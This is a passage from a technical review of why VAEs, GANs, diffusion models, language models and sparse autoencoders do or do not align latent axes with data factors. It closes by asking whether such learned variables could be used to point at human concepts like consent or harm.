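*Spatial Dependency Networks* (2021) reports a similar benefit from a different kind of image layer. Under the same β-VAE objective, a decoder with the new layers gave more disentangled codes than a standard convolutional one, although earlier work had suggested that powerful decoders harm the code. The new network also had a much better ELBO under the ordinary VAE objective, so it isn't clear whether the particular design helped or whether any decoder that fits the images better would have done the same.

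*Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (Steier, 2026) separates the effects of task, design and data more explicitly, although its models predict molecular properties instead of generating examples. It examines ten networks from five families. The two factors, known in advance, are a molecule's composition (which atoms it contains) and its geometry (how they are arranged). Steier removed everything in each network's representation that a linear model could predict from composition, then used a second linear model to predict an electronic property, the HOMO–LUMO gap, from what was left. The score is the share of the gap's variance that the second model explained.

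- **Training task:** a network called PaiNN scored 0.53 when trained to predict the gap and 0.31 when trained to predict energy. For MACE, another network, the scores were 0.44 and 0.08.
- **Built-in symmetry:** PaiNN and MACE contain features that rotate along with the molecule, while SchNet does not. Among models trained on energy, PaiNN's 0.31 was only slightly above SchNet's 0.26, and MACE's 0.08 was far below it.
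- **Data diversity:** a MACE model trained on energies and forces from millions of varied structures scored 0.36, compared with 0.10 for one trained for 97 epochs on small organic molecules.

The comparisons of training tasks are the best controlled because each holds the network design fixed. The data comparison is weaker because Steier describes the two MACE models as having identical architecture but lists 3.7 million parameters for one and 0.73 million for the other.

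The choice of test also partly explains why the task appears important, since a network trained to predict the gap should make the gap easy to extract. On another property, vibrational energy, the energy-trained PaiNN scored higher (0.25 against 0.19). The study is therefore evidence that training determines which known factors are easy to extract. It doesn't show that either factor would occupy its own latent variable, or that an unsupervised model would find it.

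### Why the axes take so long to align

Even when the objective has a unique best orientation, training may take a long time to find it, as linear autoencoders show. *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* (Kunin, Bloom and colleagues, 2019) proves that an equal penalty on all squared weights leaves only a rotation of the code undetermined. *Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually* (Bao, Lucas and colleagues, 2020) removes this freedom by penalising each latent variable's weights by a different amount. The best solution then assigns the direction of greatest variance to the latent variable with the smallest penalty, the direction of next greatest variance to the one with the next smallest penalty, and so on.

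Bao and colleagues compare the loss to a narrow circular valley. Moving across the valley changes the reconstruction, so the sides are steep and training quickly reaches the floor. Moving along the floor only rotates the code, changing the small penalty but not the reconstruction. If the loss curves 1,000 times more sharply across the valley than along it, a step size that removes all the error across the valley in one step removes only 0.1% of the error along it.

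The ratio of the sharpest to the gentlest curvature is the condition number, and plain gradient descent needs a number of steps roughly proportional to it. For *k* latent variables and principal variances λ<sub>1</sub> (the largest) to λ<sub>k</sub> (the smallest), Bao and colleagues proved that near the best solution it is at least

$$2(k-1)\Big(\frac{1}{\lambda_k}-\frac{1}{\lambda_1}\Big)\big[(\lambda_2-\lambda_k)+\dots+(\lambda_{k-1}-\lambda_k)\big].$$

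If the variances are the whole numbers from *k* down to 1, this bound is 38 for five latent variables, 583 for ten and 6,173 for twenty. It assumes the best choice of penalties, which would require knowing the variances beforehand.

In experiments on MNIST with 20 latent variables, the penalised autoencoders aligned slowly under gradient descent with momentum. Adam sped up alignment in both these autoencoders and a linear VAE with a diagonal posterior. But on artificial data with many latent variables, the penalised autoencoders didn't come close to alignment within 50,000 passes through the data, even with Adam.

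Bao and colleagues then added a small rotation to each update, based on the correlations between latent variables. The encoder and decoder rotate together, so the reconstruction doesn't change. Alignment became much faster, which shows that the delay comes from the weak penalty, not from a general limit of gradient-based training.

The linear VAEs that Allen trained showed the same lag. In these models, the weak preference comes from a diagonal posterior. Allen attributes their slower training to how slowly their axes align.

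Alignment barely affects the loss, so the code can still be rotating when the reconstruction error levels off. Stopping training at that point may leave the code partly mixed. This is well established for linear models. It is plausible for deep VAEs, which also have a weak preference for particular axes, but the bound on the condition number doesn't cover them.

### Which solution training reaches

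With nonlinear decoders, training longer may not be enough to reach a correct solution. *Variational autoencoders in the presence of low-dimensional data* (Koehler, Mehta and colleagues, 2021) studies VAEs that learn the pixel noise τ as well as the decoder, using data that vary in fewer directions than there are pixels. If the reconstructions become perfect, τ can shrink to zero and the loss falls without limit. Many solutions, including wrong ones, achieve this.

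Suppose the data lie along a line in a space of three pixels, and the VAE has three latent variables. A decoder that uses one latent variable can generate exactly that line, while a decoder that uses two generates a plane containing it. Both can reconstruct every data point. As τ shrinks, the loss falls like 2 log τ for the line and log τ for the plane. Neither loss has a lower bound, so the two decoders can't be compared by their minimum loss, but the line has the lower loss at any sufficiently small τ.

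For linear VAEs, Koehler and colleagues proved that gradient descent with very small steps removes the unnecessary directions at an exponential rate, as long as the weights and the noise stay bounded. So the bias towards the right solution comes partly from the path training takes. In nonlinear models, training from random starting points often produced surfaces with too many dimensions, even though the networks could represent the true surface and the reconstruction error approached zero.

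These results concern how many directions a decoder uses, not how its latent variables are oriented within them. But they show that a favourable bias in linear training can disappear when the decoder is nonlinear. Axis alignment may disappear too, because the proofs that rule out suboptimal local minima cover only linear VAEs or a simplified objective.

If a deep VAE has several minima separated by worse solutions, the random seed can determine which one training reaches, because small downhill steps can't take the network from one to another. Runs with different seeds can also disagree because the variances are equal or because the code hasn't finished rotating, but each of these three causes should produce different evidence.

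| Cause | Codes of the failed runs | Effect of longer training |
|---|---|---|
| Equal variances | Mixed at random angles | None |
| Slow alignment | Mixed by varying amounts | Less mixing |
| Competing minima | The same few mixtures recur | None |

The linear β-VAEs that Rolínek and colleagues trained on a square of data fit the first row. The failed runs on 3DShapes look more like competing minima. All four entangled models that Zietlow and colleagues examined mixed wall hue and orientation in a similar way, whereas unfinished rotation would probably have left a different mixture in each. Four models are a small sample, though, and confirming the explanation would require training such runs for longer or measuring the loss along paths between the two solutions.

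Without labels, one way to choose among runs is to pick the one with the highest ELBO. This will tend to avoid the entangled minima if they have a lower ELBO, as it did in Kumar and Poole's small two-dimensional experiment, but it won't help if they fit equally well.

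## Do GANs, diffusion models and language models recover factors for the same reasons?

GANs, diffusion models and language models have no diagonal posterior, yet people have found nameable properties in all three. If the diagonal posterior is what aligns factors with a VAE's latent axes, these other models may still contain directions that match factors, but those directions shouldn't line up with the axes unless something else aligns them.

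### Directions in GANs

A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator, which turns random codes into images, against a discriminator, which learns to distinguish those images from real ones. It has no encoder, and its codes usually come from a Gaussian with equal variance in every direction.

The rotation argument applies to GANs in its simplest form. A second generator that rotates each code and then does exactly what the first one did makes the same images equally often. No discriminator can distinguish the two generators, so the objective has the same value for both.

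In *A Spectral Regularizer for Unsupervised Disentanglement*, Ramesh, Choi and LeCun (2018) compared a GAN and a β-VAE trained on CelebA. In the β-VAE, several of the Jacobian's main directions of stretching were close to single latent axes. In the GAN, these directions showed little alignment with the axes, as the rotation argument predicts. They compared only one model of each kind, and the two also differed in size and normalisation.

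The GAN still had useful directions. In the earlier two-pixel example, rotating the code by 45 degrees changed the decoder's columns from (2, 0) and (0, 1) to (1.41, 0.71) and (−1.41, 0.71). Neither latent variable alone then moves the output purely sideways, but raising z<sub>1</sub> by 0.71 while lowering z<sub>2</sub> by 0.71 moves it by (2, 0). The singular value decomposition finds this combination. Its first right singular vector is the step of length 1 in the latent space that changes the image most, and its second is the step of length 1 that changes the image most among those at right angles to the first.

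Ramesh and colleagues found that the leading directions around a single face changed hair length and which way the head faced, and later ones changed the fringe, background and hair colour. They also followed one direction through the latent space, recomputing it after each small step. On dSprites, one such path shrank a square, turned it into a heart, enlarged the heart and then rotated it. On CelebA, the leading direction turned the head of one starting face, but for three others it changed gender, hair length or hair colour.

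Finding a direction after training is a weaker result than having a factor on an axis. An axis that tracks a factor means the same thing for every image, but the meaning of a singular vector can change from one face to the next. The singular vectors of any matrix are orthogonal, so their orthogonality isn't evidence that training favoured it. Someone also has to look through the directions and decide which ones to name.

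The images don't fully determine these directions either. Suppose we rotate each latent code about the centre by an angle that depends on its distance from the centre. This twists the latent space but leaves a round Gaussian distribution unchanged. A generator that first undoes the twist makes the same images, but its Jacobian is different, so its singular vectors generally are too.

### PCA inside a GAN

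In *GANSpace*, Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020) looked for directions that apply to all images. They used StyleGAN, which passes the random code through eight layers to produce a second code, *w*, and generates the image from *w*. They sampled many random codes, computed *w* for each and ran PCA on the results. BigGAN, another generator, has no *w*, so they ran PCA on the outputs of its first linear layer and used regression to find matching directions in the original code.

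In a test on pictures of cats, PCA separated pose from appearance better than random directions did. When Härkönen and colleagues fixed the first eight of the 512 principal coordinates and randomised the rest, the pose stayed roughly the same while the cat's appearance and the background changed. When they fixed eight random directions instead, almost everything changed.

PCA works here because the *w* codes vary more in some directions than in others. The part of StyleGAN2 that turns these codes into images may have few preferred directions of its own. Wei, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *Orthogonal Jacobian Regularization for Unsupervised Disentanglement in Image Generation*, point out that StyleGAN2's training includes a penalty that pushes the columns of this network's Jacobian to be orthogonal and equally long. If the penalty fully succeeded, the network would stretch every direction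 equally and the Jacobian's singular vectors would be arbitrary. Any preferred axes would then have to come from the distribution of the codes.

Many of the principal directions mixed several properties. In a StyleGAN2 trained on faces, the second component changed the direction of the head and the apparent gender. Applying it only to the first three layers gave a purer rotation, but someone had to find that range of layers by hand. Other mixtures seem to come from the training photographs. For example, making a car sportier also put it on an open road, and turning a dog often opened its mouth.

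Palaev, Lukmanov and Khan (2023), in *Exploring Semantic Variations in GAN Latent Spaces via Matrix Factorization*, found that replacing PCA with ICA gave better and less mixed edits. This makes sense because ICA, unlike PCA, can exploit non-Gaussian structure, and Härkönen and colleagues had found that the principal coordinates of *w* were not Gaussian.

Other searches define a good direction differently. *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in the GAN Latent Space* (2020) trains a set of directions together with a classifier that learns to tell their effects apart. *Disentangled Representations from Non-Disentangled Models* (2021) takes the leading singular vectors of an inner layer's Jacobian at one fixed code and uses them for all images. Both methods start from a trained generator, so neither explains why training would place a factor on an axis.

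### Penalties that align the axes

Ramesh and colleagues added a training penalty to align the generator's leading singular vectors with the first few latent axes, which the plain GAN objective doesn't do. On dSprites, this GAN had a BetaVAE score of 92%, compared with the 62% that Higgins and colleagues reported for an ordinary VAE and 99% for a β-VAE. Ramesh and colleagues needed a separate encoder to invert the generator and compute the score, and the encoder's errors may have lowered the result. The alignment was also imperfect. In one model trained on faces, three neighbouring latent variables all changed how dark the hair was.

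Peebles, Peebles and colleagues (2020), in *The Hessian Penalty*, penalised mixed second derivatives, which measure how much the effect of one latent variable depends on another. Calculating them all would be slow, so they used a shortcut:

1. Draw a random vector *v* whose entries are all 1 or −1.
2. Run the generator at *z* + 0.1*v*, *z* and *z* − 0.1*v*, and use the three outputs to estimate the second derivative along *v*.
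3. Repeat with other random vectors, usually only two in total, and penalise the variance of the estimates.

With two latent variables, the second derivative along (1, 1) is the sum of the two unmixed second derivatives plus twice the mixed one. Along (1, −1), it is the same sum minus twice the mixed one. The two values are equal only if the mixed derivative is zero.

Wei and colleagues instead penalised the squared inner products between the Jacobian's columns. In training their GANs, they applied this penalty to the outputs of the generator's earlier layers, not to the final image. The two-pixel example shows how the two penalties would favour different solutions if both were applied directly to the image. The generator in that example is linear, so its second derivatives are zero and the Hessian Penalty is the same in every orientation. The orthogonality penalty increases with the rotation,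 because the inner product of the columns changes from 0 to −1.5.

The two penalties differ in the opposite way for a disc. The Hessian Penalty, like an additive decoder, discourages separate latent variables for position and size, whereas the orthogonality penalty allows them because their Jacobian columns are orthogonal. This fits what Wei and colleagues saw on dSprites, judging by eye. Their GAN, trained with the orthogonality penalty, separated all five factors and left its sixth latent variable unused, while a GAN trained with the Hessian Penalty mixed position with rotation and size with shape.

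The numerical comparison used a score that measures how well a classifier can tell from a pair of images which latent variable changed. CLEVR images show simple three-dimensional objects. The Simple set has one object and four factors, and the Complex set has two objects and ten factors. Edges+Shoes mixes photographs of shoes with outline drawings. SeFa replaces the axes of the trained plain GAN with the singular vectors of its first layer's weights.

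| Dataset and number of latent variables | Plain GAN | SeFa | Hessian Penalty | Orthogonality penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edges+Shoes, 12 | 15.5 | 24.1 | 28.6 | 32.3 |
| CLEVR-Simple, 12 | 27.2 | 58.4 | 71.3 | 76.9 |
| CLEVR-Complex, 12 | 25.5 | 30.9 | 42.9 | 48.8 |
| CLEVR-Simple, 3 | 40.2 | 42.0 | 79.2 | 90.7 |

SeFa changes the axes without retraining the generator. On CLEVR-Simple, this doubled the score (SeFa column), so the plain GAN already contained distinct directions that its own axes mixed. Both penalties raised the score further.

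The highest score in the table is in the last row, where the model has only three latent variables for four factors. A high score therefore doesn't show that each factor has its own axis. A classifier has an easier task with three options than with twelve, and it can succeed if the changes are distinguishable, even if they don't match single factors. Wei and colleagues also give only one score per setting, with no spread across seeds. Both penalties made the images less realistic on Edges+Shoes and CLEVR-Complex.

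The pictures are more direct evidence. When Peebles and colleagues trained a plain GAN on Edges+Shoes, no latent variable switched cleanly between drawings and photographs. After they continued training with the penalty, one variable did, producing drawings at values below zero and photographs at values above it. On images of a cube that moved along one line, the penalty turned off all but one of the 12 latent variables. It was less successful on CLEVR-Complex, where one latent variable changed the colour of both objects.

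Allen takes these experiments as evidence that disentanglement depends on the decoder's derivatives, whatever method shapes them. The experiments fit this view, since GANs acquired interpretable axes without an encoder or noise added to the code. But they also support the rotation argument, because the axes appeared only after researchers changed the objective.

### Directions in diffusion models

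A diffusion model uses a network called a denoiser, which is trained to recover clean images from noisy ones. To make a new image, the model starts with pure noise and removes it in many small steps.

The denoiser's input is a noisy image with as many numbers as its output, so there is no short code whose axes could match factors. Researchers have still found semantic directions in two places. In 2023, Kwon, Jeong and Uh found them in the innermost layer of the denoiser, using text descriptions to choose them. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Low-Dimensional Subspaces in Diffusion Models for Controllable Image Editing*, found them in the noisy image itself, without text or labels, and their method can edit one part of a picture.

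1. Run the denoising process backwards from the picture to a middle noise level.
2. Compute the Jacobian of the predicted clean image with respect to the noisy one, but only for a region that the user has marked, such as the eyes.
3. Take one of its leading singular vectors and remove the part that would change the rest of the picture.
4. Shift the noisy image along the remaining direction and denoise it.

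Human judges rated 80% of these edits successful, compared with 32% to 55% for five other methods. The same direction usually worked on other images. *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality* (2024) also used singular vectors of the denoiser's Jacobian to change gender, hairstyle and colour.

The method is unsupervised only in a limited sense, because the user's choice of region rules out most possible directions. Some familiar properties, such as glasses and curly hair, were also hard to find this way, so Chen and colleagues used a text prompt to supply the directions for them.

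### Why a denoiser has such directions

For diffusion models, there is an exact explanation of what the directions are. An ideal denoiser outputs the average of all the clean images that could have produced the noisy one, weighted by their probability. Graikos, Jojic and Samaras (2026), in *On the spectral properties of generative denoiser Jacobians*, write the noisy image as *x*<sub>t</sub> = *tx*<sub>0</sub> + (1 − *t*)ε, where *x*<sub>0</sub> is the clean image and ε is Gaussian noise. The ideal denoiser's Jacobian is then

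$$J = \frac{t}{(1-t)^2}\,\mathrm{Cov}(x_0\,|\,x_t).$$

The covariance describes how the clean images consistent with the noisy one differ from each other. Its eigenvectors are the principal components of those images, so the Jacobian gives a local PCA. If a noisy portrait leaves it unclear which way the head is facing, one of the main components will correspond to turning the head.

Suppose the clean data are a Gaussian cloud with variance 4 horizontally and 1 vertically, and *t* = 0.5. Given the noisy input, the clean data have variances of 0.8 and 0.5, and the formula multiplies both by 2. A small horizontal change in the noisy input therefore changes the output by 1.6 times as much, while a vertical change changes it by the same amount. If the two variances were equal, any pair of perpendicular directions would do equally well, as in a VAE.

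The data and the noise level determine the ideal denoiser, and therefore its Jacobian. The Jacobian avoids the ambiguity of GANs and VAEs, whose codes can be twisted or rotated without changing the images. But it identifies principal components, which need not be factors. For the two school tests, the ideal denoiser's leading direction is the same mixture of coaching and reading ability that the linear VAE learned.

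Real denoisers are not ideal, and their Jacobians aren't exactly symmetric. Graikos and colleagues compared three image generators trained on the same photographs and found that the better generators had larger eigenvalues, especially in the early and middle steps of denoising. The models' denoising errors were too similar to distinguish them. Three models are too few to establish a general rule, so the researchers also changed the eigenvalues during training. Strengthening the response along the main directions improved image quality, as did suppressing the response to irrelevant noise, and doing both helped most. This suggests that good generation depends partly on these directions, but the study didn't test whether each direction changed a single property.

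Chen and colleagues found that, at middle noise levels, the Jacobians they measured had a numerical rank below a tenth of the number of pixels, which means they had few main directions. To explain this, they prove that an ideal denoiser has a low-rank Jacobian if the data come from several Gaussians, each confined to its own low-dimensional subspace. The theorem helps explain why edits along the singular vectors still look like real images. It can't explain why those edits change one nameable property at a time, because it assumes a round Gaussian within each subspace, which has no preferred axes.

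How a network computes these directions is a separate question. *Toward a mechanistic understanding of inference in visual cortex and diffusion models* (2026) reports that when the input contains broken contours, the dominant eigenvectors trace complete contours across the gaps. In a specially built sparse coding model, the neurons involved were those tuned to the orientation of the completed contour. The paper says the process is still a black box in standard diffusion models.

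### Adding a code to a diffusion model

The denoiser in a diffusion model can also receive a separate code along with the noisy input. In *Can Diffusion Models Disentangle?*, Wang, Mirza and colleagues (2025) studied when this code can separate content from style, for example the words in a recording from the speaker's voice. They assume that the style of every example is known and add a penalty if the code carries more information than the content requires. Under further smoothness conditions, they prove that the best code is nearly independent of the style.

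A code can be independent of the style and still fail to preserve the content, a problem that Wang and colleagues call content distortion. In the earlier example of a disc with two positions (*p* = ±1) and two sizes (*s* = ±1), suppose that size is the known style and the code is *ps*. The code is independent of size, and together they determine the position, because multiplying *ps* by *s* gives *p*. But if we keep the code fixed and change the size, the disc moves to the other side.

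Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by training on altered copies of each example that keep the content but change the style. They also show that the problem does not arise in linear models where content and style occupy orthogonal subspaces. Both results separate the content variables from the style variables but do not determine the axes within either group.

### Language models and linear maps

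A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text before it. It generates text by choosing a token, adding it to the text and predicting again.

In most language models, the last layer turns the preceding text *x* into a vector *f*(*x*) and compares it with a vector *g*(*y*) for each possible token *y*. The probability of a token is proportional to the exponential of the inner product of the two vectors. For any two tokens *y* and *y*<sub>0</sub>, this gives

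$$\log\frac{p(y|x)}{p(y_0|x)} = f(x)^\top\big(g(y) - g(y_0)\big).$$

Roeder, Metz and Kingma used this form in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2021) to show how far prediction determines the representation. Suppose two models with *d*-dimensional vectors make identical predictions for every text. The right-hand side must then be the same in both. Choose *d* tokens whose differences from *y*<sub>0</sub> point in independent directions in both models, and collect these differences as the columns of matrices *L* and *L*′. Then

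$$L^\top f(x) = L'^\top f'(x), \qquad\text{so}\qquad f(x) = A f'(x) \quad\text{with}\quad A = (L^\top)^{-1}L'^\top.$$

Because the same matrix *A* works for every text, the two representations can differ by a linear map but not by the nonlinear mixing that the impossibility theorem allows. Nonlinear mixing is ruled out because a language model learns from texts paired with their next tokens, which act like labels, rather than from unlabelled examples of a single variable.

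The individual axes remain undetermined, because multiplying every *f*(*x*) by an invertible matrix and every *g*(*y*) by the inverse of its transpose leaves all the inner products unchanged. With 4,096 dimensions, this matrix has about 17 million free entries. It can stretch and shear the representation as well as rotate it, so even right angles between directions need not be preserved.

The two models share any property that linear maps preserve. For example, if a weighted sum of the coordinates in one model's representation tracks whether a sentence is in French, some weighted sum in the other model does too. *All or None* (2024), by Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, extended this result. It relaxed the condition on the tokens and proved that, under suitable conditions, several kinds of linear structure hold either in all models with the same predictions or in none. One such structure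 is that the difference between "easy" and "easiest" is parallel to the difference between "lucky" and "luckiest".

Real models never make exactly the same predictions. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, proved that two models can have dissimilar representations even when the KL divergence between their predictions is very small. So the exact theorem doesn't guarantee that two well-trained models will have similar representations. These results also concern the final representation, whereas much work on interpreting language models studies inner layers.

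The architecture and optimiser can favour some axes even when the prediction objective does not. In 2023, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah found unusually large values along a few axes of the vector that carries information between a language model's layers, and identified the Adam optimiser as the most likely cause. However, an axis with such values need not correspond to a factor that a person could name.

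### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder looks for interpretable directions in a trained language model's activations, the vectors that one of its layers produces. It represents each activation *x* as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i a_i d_i, \qquad \text{minimising}\quad \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i |a_i|$$

Here *d*<sub>i</sub> is the direction of feature *i*, *a*<sub>i</sub> ≥ 0 is its strength, *b* is a constant and *x̂* is the sum on the right of the first formula. There are usually many more features than *x* has dimensions. A common variant called TopK drops the penalty and keeps only the *k* strongest features. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) found many features in a small language model, including some that responded to Arabic script and others that responded to DNA sequences.

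Sparsity breaks the rotation symmetry in the same way as Rhodes and Lee's penalty on the Jacobian's entries. If one feature is active with strength 1, rotating it and a perpendicular feature by 45 degrees raises the sum of strengths from 1 to 1.41.

Unlike a VAE's diagonal noise, sparsity doesn't require orthogonal directions. In the school example, suppose most pupils had either coaching or extra reading ability, but not both. Their scores would lie mostly along two lines that meet at 45 degrees. A sparse autoencoder could recover both causes, whereas a linear VAE would still learn the perpendicular mixtures.

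The assumption can also fail. If two perpendicular features are often active together, each with strength 1, the penalty is 2 for representing them separately but only 1.41 for representing their combination as a single feature. The penalty then favours the combination, even if a person would name the two properties separately.

Training the same sparse autoencoder with different seeds tests how well sparsity fixes the directions. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports this test on a layer of the language model Llama 3 8B. Only 30% of the roughly 131,000 features in each autoencoder recurred across seeds. The language model was the same each time, so the disagreement came from the autoencoders. Autoencoders trained with a penalty on feature strengths were more consistent than TopK ones. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the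 features are a useful way to break down the activations but not a complete list of what the model uses.

Later results are more encouraging. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, paired up the features from different runs and reported an average similarity of 0.80 for well-chosen TopK autoencoders on language model activations. This is compatible with the 30% because the two figures measure different things. The average would also be 0.80 if half the features matched perfectly and the other half had a similarity of 0.6.

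*Archetypal SAE* (Fel et al., 2025) improved stability in vision models by requiring each direction to be a weighted average of real data points. This requirement is a further inductive bias, which suggests that sparsity alone allowed several solutions.

### How much of the VAE account is general?

The rotation argument applies more fully across these model types than the other arguments do. A plain GAN's axes are arbitrary, as the argument predicts, and in language models the ambiguity extends from rotations to all invertible linear maps.

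Diffusion models also perform local PCA, as a result of their training objective, whereas in VAEs it results from the shape of the noise added to the latent code. Local PCA still cannot separate directions with equal variance, and the directions it finds still depend on the units of the data. Many diffusion models denoise the compressed output of a VAE instead of pixels, so replacing that VAE could change which directions have the most variance.

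The mechanism that aligns a VAE's axes doesn't carry over to GANs, diffusion models or language models. Simon and colleagues argue that orthogonality explains why some methods for GANs and diffusion models succeed. This is plausible for the GAN that Wei and colleagues trained, because its penalty affects the generator in the same way that diagonal noise affects a VAE's decoder. It is less convincing for the diffusion method of Chen and colleagues, which Simon and colleagues also cite. That method computes singular vectors after training rather than training the model to be orthogonal, and singular vectors are orthogonal in any model.

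Language models have the least in common with VAEs. Prediction determines their final representation up to a linear map, and the proof relies on neither pixel variance nor orthogonality. After training, researchers choose individual directions by assuming sparsity, but different seeds still give partly different directions.

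## Can these biases be relied on to find human concepts?

If training reliably produced variables that match human concepts, people might be able to tell an AI system what they value by pointing at its own variables. Instead of defining harm in words, they could find the variable that tracks it and train the system to keep that variable low. The argument for this hope has four steps:

1. The data have natural factors, which are the same for every observer.
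2. Training finds those factors.
3. The factors match the concepts people use.
4. People can therefore specify what they value in terms of the model's variables.

*Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* (Wentworth, 2021) gives the best-known version. Wentworth observes that most details of a system have no effect far away. For example, a gas has far too many molecules to list, but a thermometer on the other side of a wall responds to little more than the gas's temperature. Wentworth proposes that short summaries of this kind are the objects and concepts people normally use, and that many kinds of learner will find roughly the same ones. If so, these summaries include the inputs to human values, and aligning AI with those values would be much simpler.

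### Is there one natural set of factors?

Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, separate the claim that many learners use similar abstractions from a particular mathematical theory of what those abstractions are. Learners could share abstractions even if this theory were wrong. The paper also criticises the theoretical progress so far, its relevance to alignment and the research methods.

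A commenter on Wentworth's post argues that an abstraction can be useful without being unique. Alignment becomes much easier only if people and AI systems use the same abstractions, and the commenter doubts that they must, because competing schools of science can describe the same phenomenon differently. *Abstractions are not Natural* also opposes the hypothesis, and overlaps substantially with an earlier post, *Natural abstractions are observer-dependent*. The cloud of dots is a small example of the problem, since its Cartesian and polar descriptions both have independent factors and orthogonal columns.

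In *Natural Latents* (2025), Wentworth and Lorell gave conditions under which two learners must share a variable. Suppose the data come in two parts, *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub>, and two learners make the same predictions about them. One learner has a variable *A* that can be computed from either part alone. The other has a variable *B* that explains all the dependence between the parts, so that *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub> are independent once *B* is known. Then *B* determines *A*. Because *A* is a function of each part, it must be independent of itself once *B* is known, which is possible only if *A* can no longer vary.

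Two long batches of tosses of the same biased coin nearly meet these conditions. Either batch reveals the bias, and nothing else connects them. Any learner that accounts for the similarity between the batches must therefore have the bias somewhere in its latent variables.

This result determines what information learners share, but not which coordinates they use to represent it. Suppose we cut a picture of a disc down the middle. Each half shows the disc's colour and radius, so any learner that explains why the halves match must represent both. But a code that holds (colour + radius, colour − radius) explains the match just as well as one that holds colour and radius separately. To identify a single variable, we also need the coordinates, which still have to come from an inductive bias.

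Duan and colleagues assume that several processes could plausibly have produced the same data, and they count a model as disentangled if it inverts any one of them. This is a sensible standard for comparing models, but a model that meets it may not use the factors its user had in mind.

### From simulated pictures to real ones

Most of the evidence that training finds the factors comes from computer-generated images. Gondal, Wüthrich and colleagues used real photographs in *On the Transfer of Inductive Bias from Simulation to the Real World* (2019). They built a rig in which a robot arm moved objects in front of a camera, and took over a million photographs that varied in seven factors, including the object's colour, shape, size and position. Locatello and colleagues later added this dataset, MPI3D, to their study. Gondal and colleagues also made two simulated versions of the same scenes.

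In Gondal and colleagues' experiments, models trained on simulated images transferred poorly to photographs, but the method and settings chosen using the simulations did carry over. Locatello and colleagues found that settings tuned on one dataset were little better than random ones on another. The two results are compatible because Gondal and colleagues' simulations copied the scenes in the photographs, and building such a copy requires already knowing the factors.

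*On the Transfer of Disentangled Representations in Realistic Settings* (Dittadi, Träuble and colleagues, 2020) used a more complicated robot scene, with a million simulated images and over 1,800 labelled photographs. More disentangled models generally did better on later tasks under unfamiliar conditions, which is encouraging evidence that disentanglement is useful outside simulations. However, in both studies the researchers controlled the scene and decided in advance what would vary.

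In October 2026, Santamaria and colleagues wrote that the diagonal-posterior explanation had still been tested almost exclusively on synthetic benchmarks. Their own study tested it on colour in natural photographs, where the larger models usually mixed the expected axes across channels.

### Factors that occur together

In everyday data, factors are often correlated. Keyboards tend to appear near monitors, and cows on grass. Such correlations can prevent even a linear VAE from recovering the factors. Suppose two correlated factors each have variance 1 and their effects on the pixels are orthogonal. The VAE learns the principal directions of the data, and the table shows how far these are from the factors' own directions.

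| Correlation between the factors | Equal effects on the pixels | One column twice as long as the other |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Undetermined | 0° |
| 0.2 | 45° | 7° |
| 0.5 | 45° | 17° |
| 0.8 | 45° | 23° |

When the factors have equal effects, even a slight correlation produces the worst possible mixture, because nothing else determines the axes. If one factor has a larger effect, the error instead grows with the correlation. The axes a nonlinear VAE learns also depend on local structure, so these results are only a guide to what deep models do.

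In *On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data*, Träuble and colleagues trained 4,260 deep models on datasets in which they had deliberately correlated some factors. The models' latent variables reflected those correlations. A model that learns from such data may therefore treat two things as one because they usually occur together. Simon and colleagues' theorem allows correlation if every combination of factor values can occur, but a finite dataset may contain very few of the rare combinations.

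Labels don't automatically solve the problem. *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (Funke, Vicol and colleagues, 2021) works out a case in which two attributes have a correlation of 0.8. The model saw a noisy measurement of each attribute, with noise variance a tenth of the attribute's variance, and was given the true values of both during training. The table shows how much of the attributes' variance each model explained, first on data like the training data and then on data without the correlation.

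| What training required | Correlation 0.8 | Correlation 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate predictions | 91.9% | 87.6% |
| Accurate predictions from independent latent variables | 69.8% | 65.0% |
| Accurate predictions from latent variables that are independent once an attribute is known | 90.9% | 90.9% |

The model trained only for accuracy used each attribute to predict the other, which stopped working when the correlation disappeared. Forcing the latent variables to be independent was much worse, because they then couldn't represent correlated attributes. The conditional requirement in the last row solved the problem, but it needs the attributes' true values, which an unsupervised VAE doesn't have.

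### Concepts that change few pixels, or none

A concept can matter a lot to people but barely affect an image. Suppose a VAE trains on 64-by-64-pixel scans of a consent form. A tick in the box turns nine white pixels black, and half the forms are ticked, so the tick adds 9 × 0.25 = 2.25 to the total pixel variance. Slight variation in the scanner's brightness, with a standard deviation of 0.05 in every pixel, adds 4,096 × 0.0025 = 10.24. A linear β-VAE with β = 4 and a pixel noise variance of 1 does not encode any direction with a variance below 4, so it would encode the brightness and ignore the tick.

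A lower β or a different reconstruction loss could bring the tick back, but no such change can help if the concept makes no difference to the image. Two people may sign the same form in the same way, one freely and the other under threat. An encoder gives identical images identical codes, so no latent variable computed from these scans can distinguish valid consent from coercion. Harm has the same problem, because a surgeon and an attacker can make the same cut. Whether the cut is harmful depends on its purpose, whether the person agreed to it, and what would have happened without it.

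Text contains more information about consent than images do, since people write about threats, reasons and consequences, so a language model could represent consent much better than an image model can. But people apply the concept differently for different purposes. A fifteen-year-old can usually agree to a haircut but not to a loan, and a doctor needs fuller agreement for surgery than for taking a temperature. A model might have several variables related to consent, each suitable for some of these purposes, and people would still have to decide which one to use.

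The commenter who doubts that abstractions are unique is still optimistic, because an AI system might learn a range of useful abstractions wide enough to include the ones people need and small enough to search. This is more plausible than uniqueness, but it means the model's variables are only candidates that someone has to check.

### Pointing at a variable that is slightly wrong

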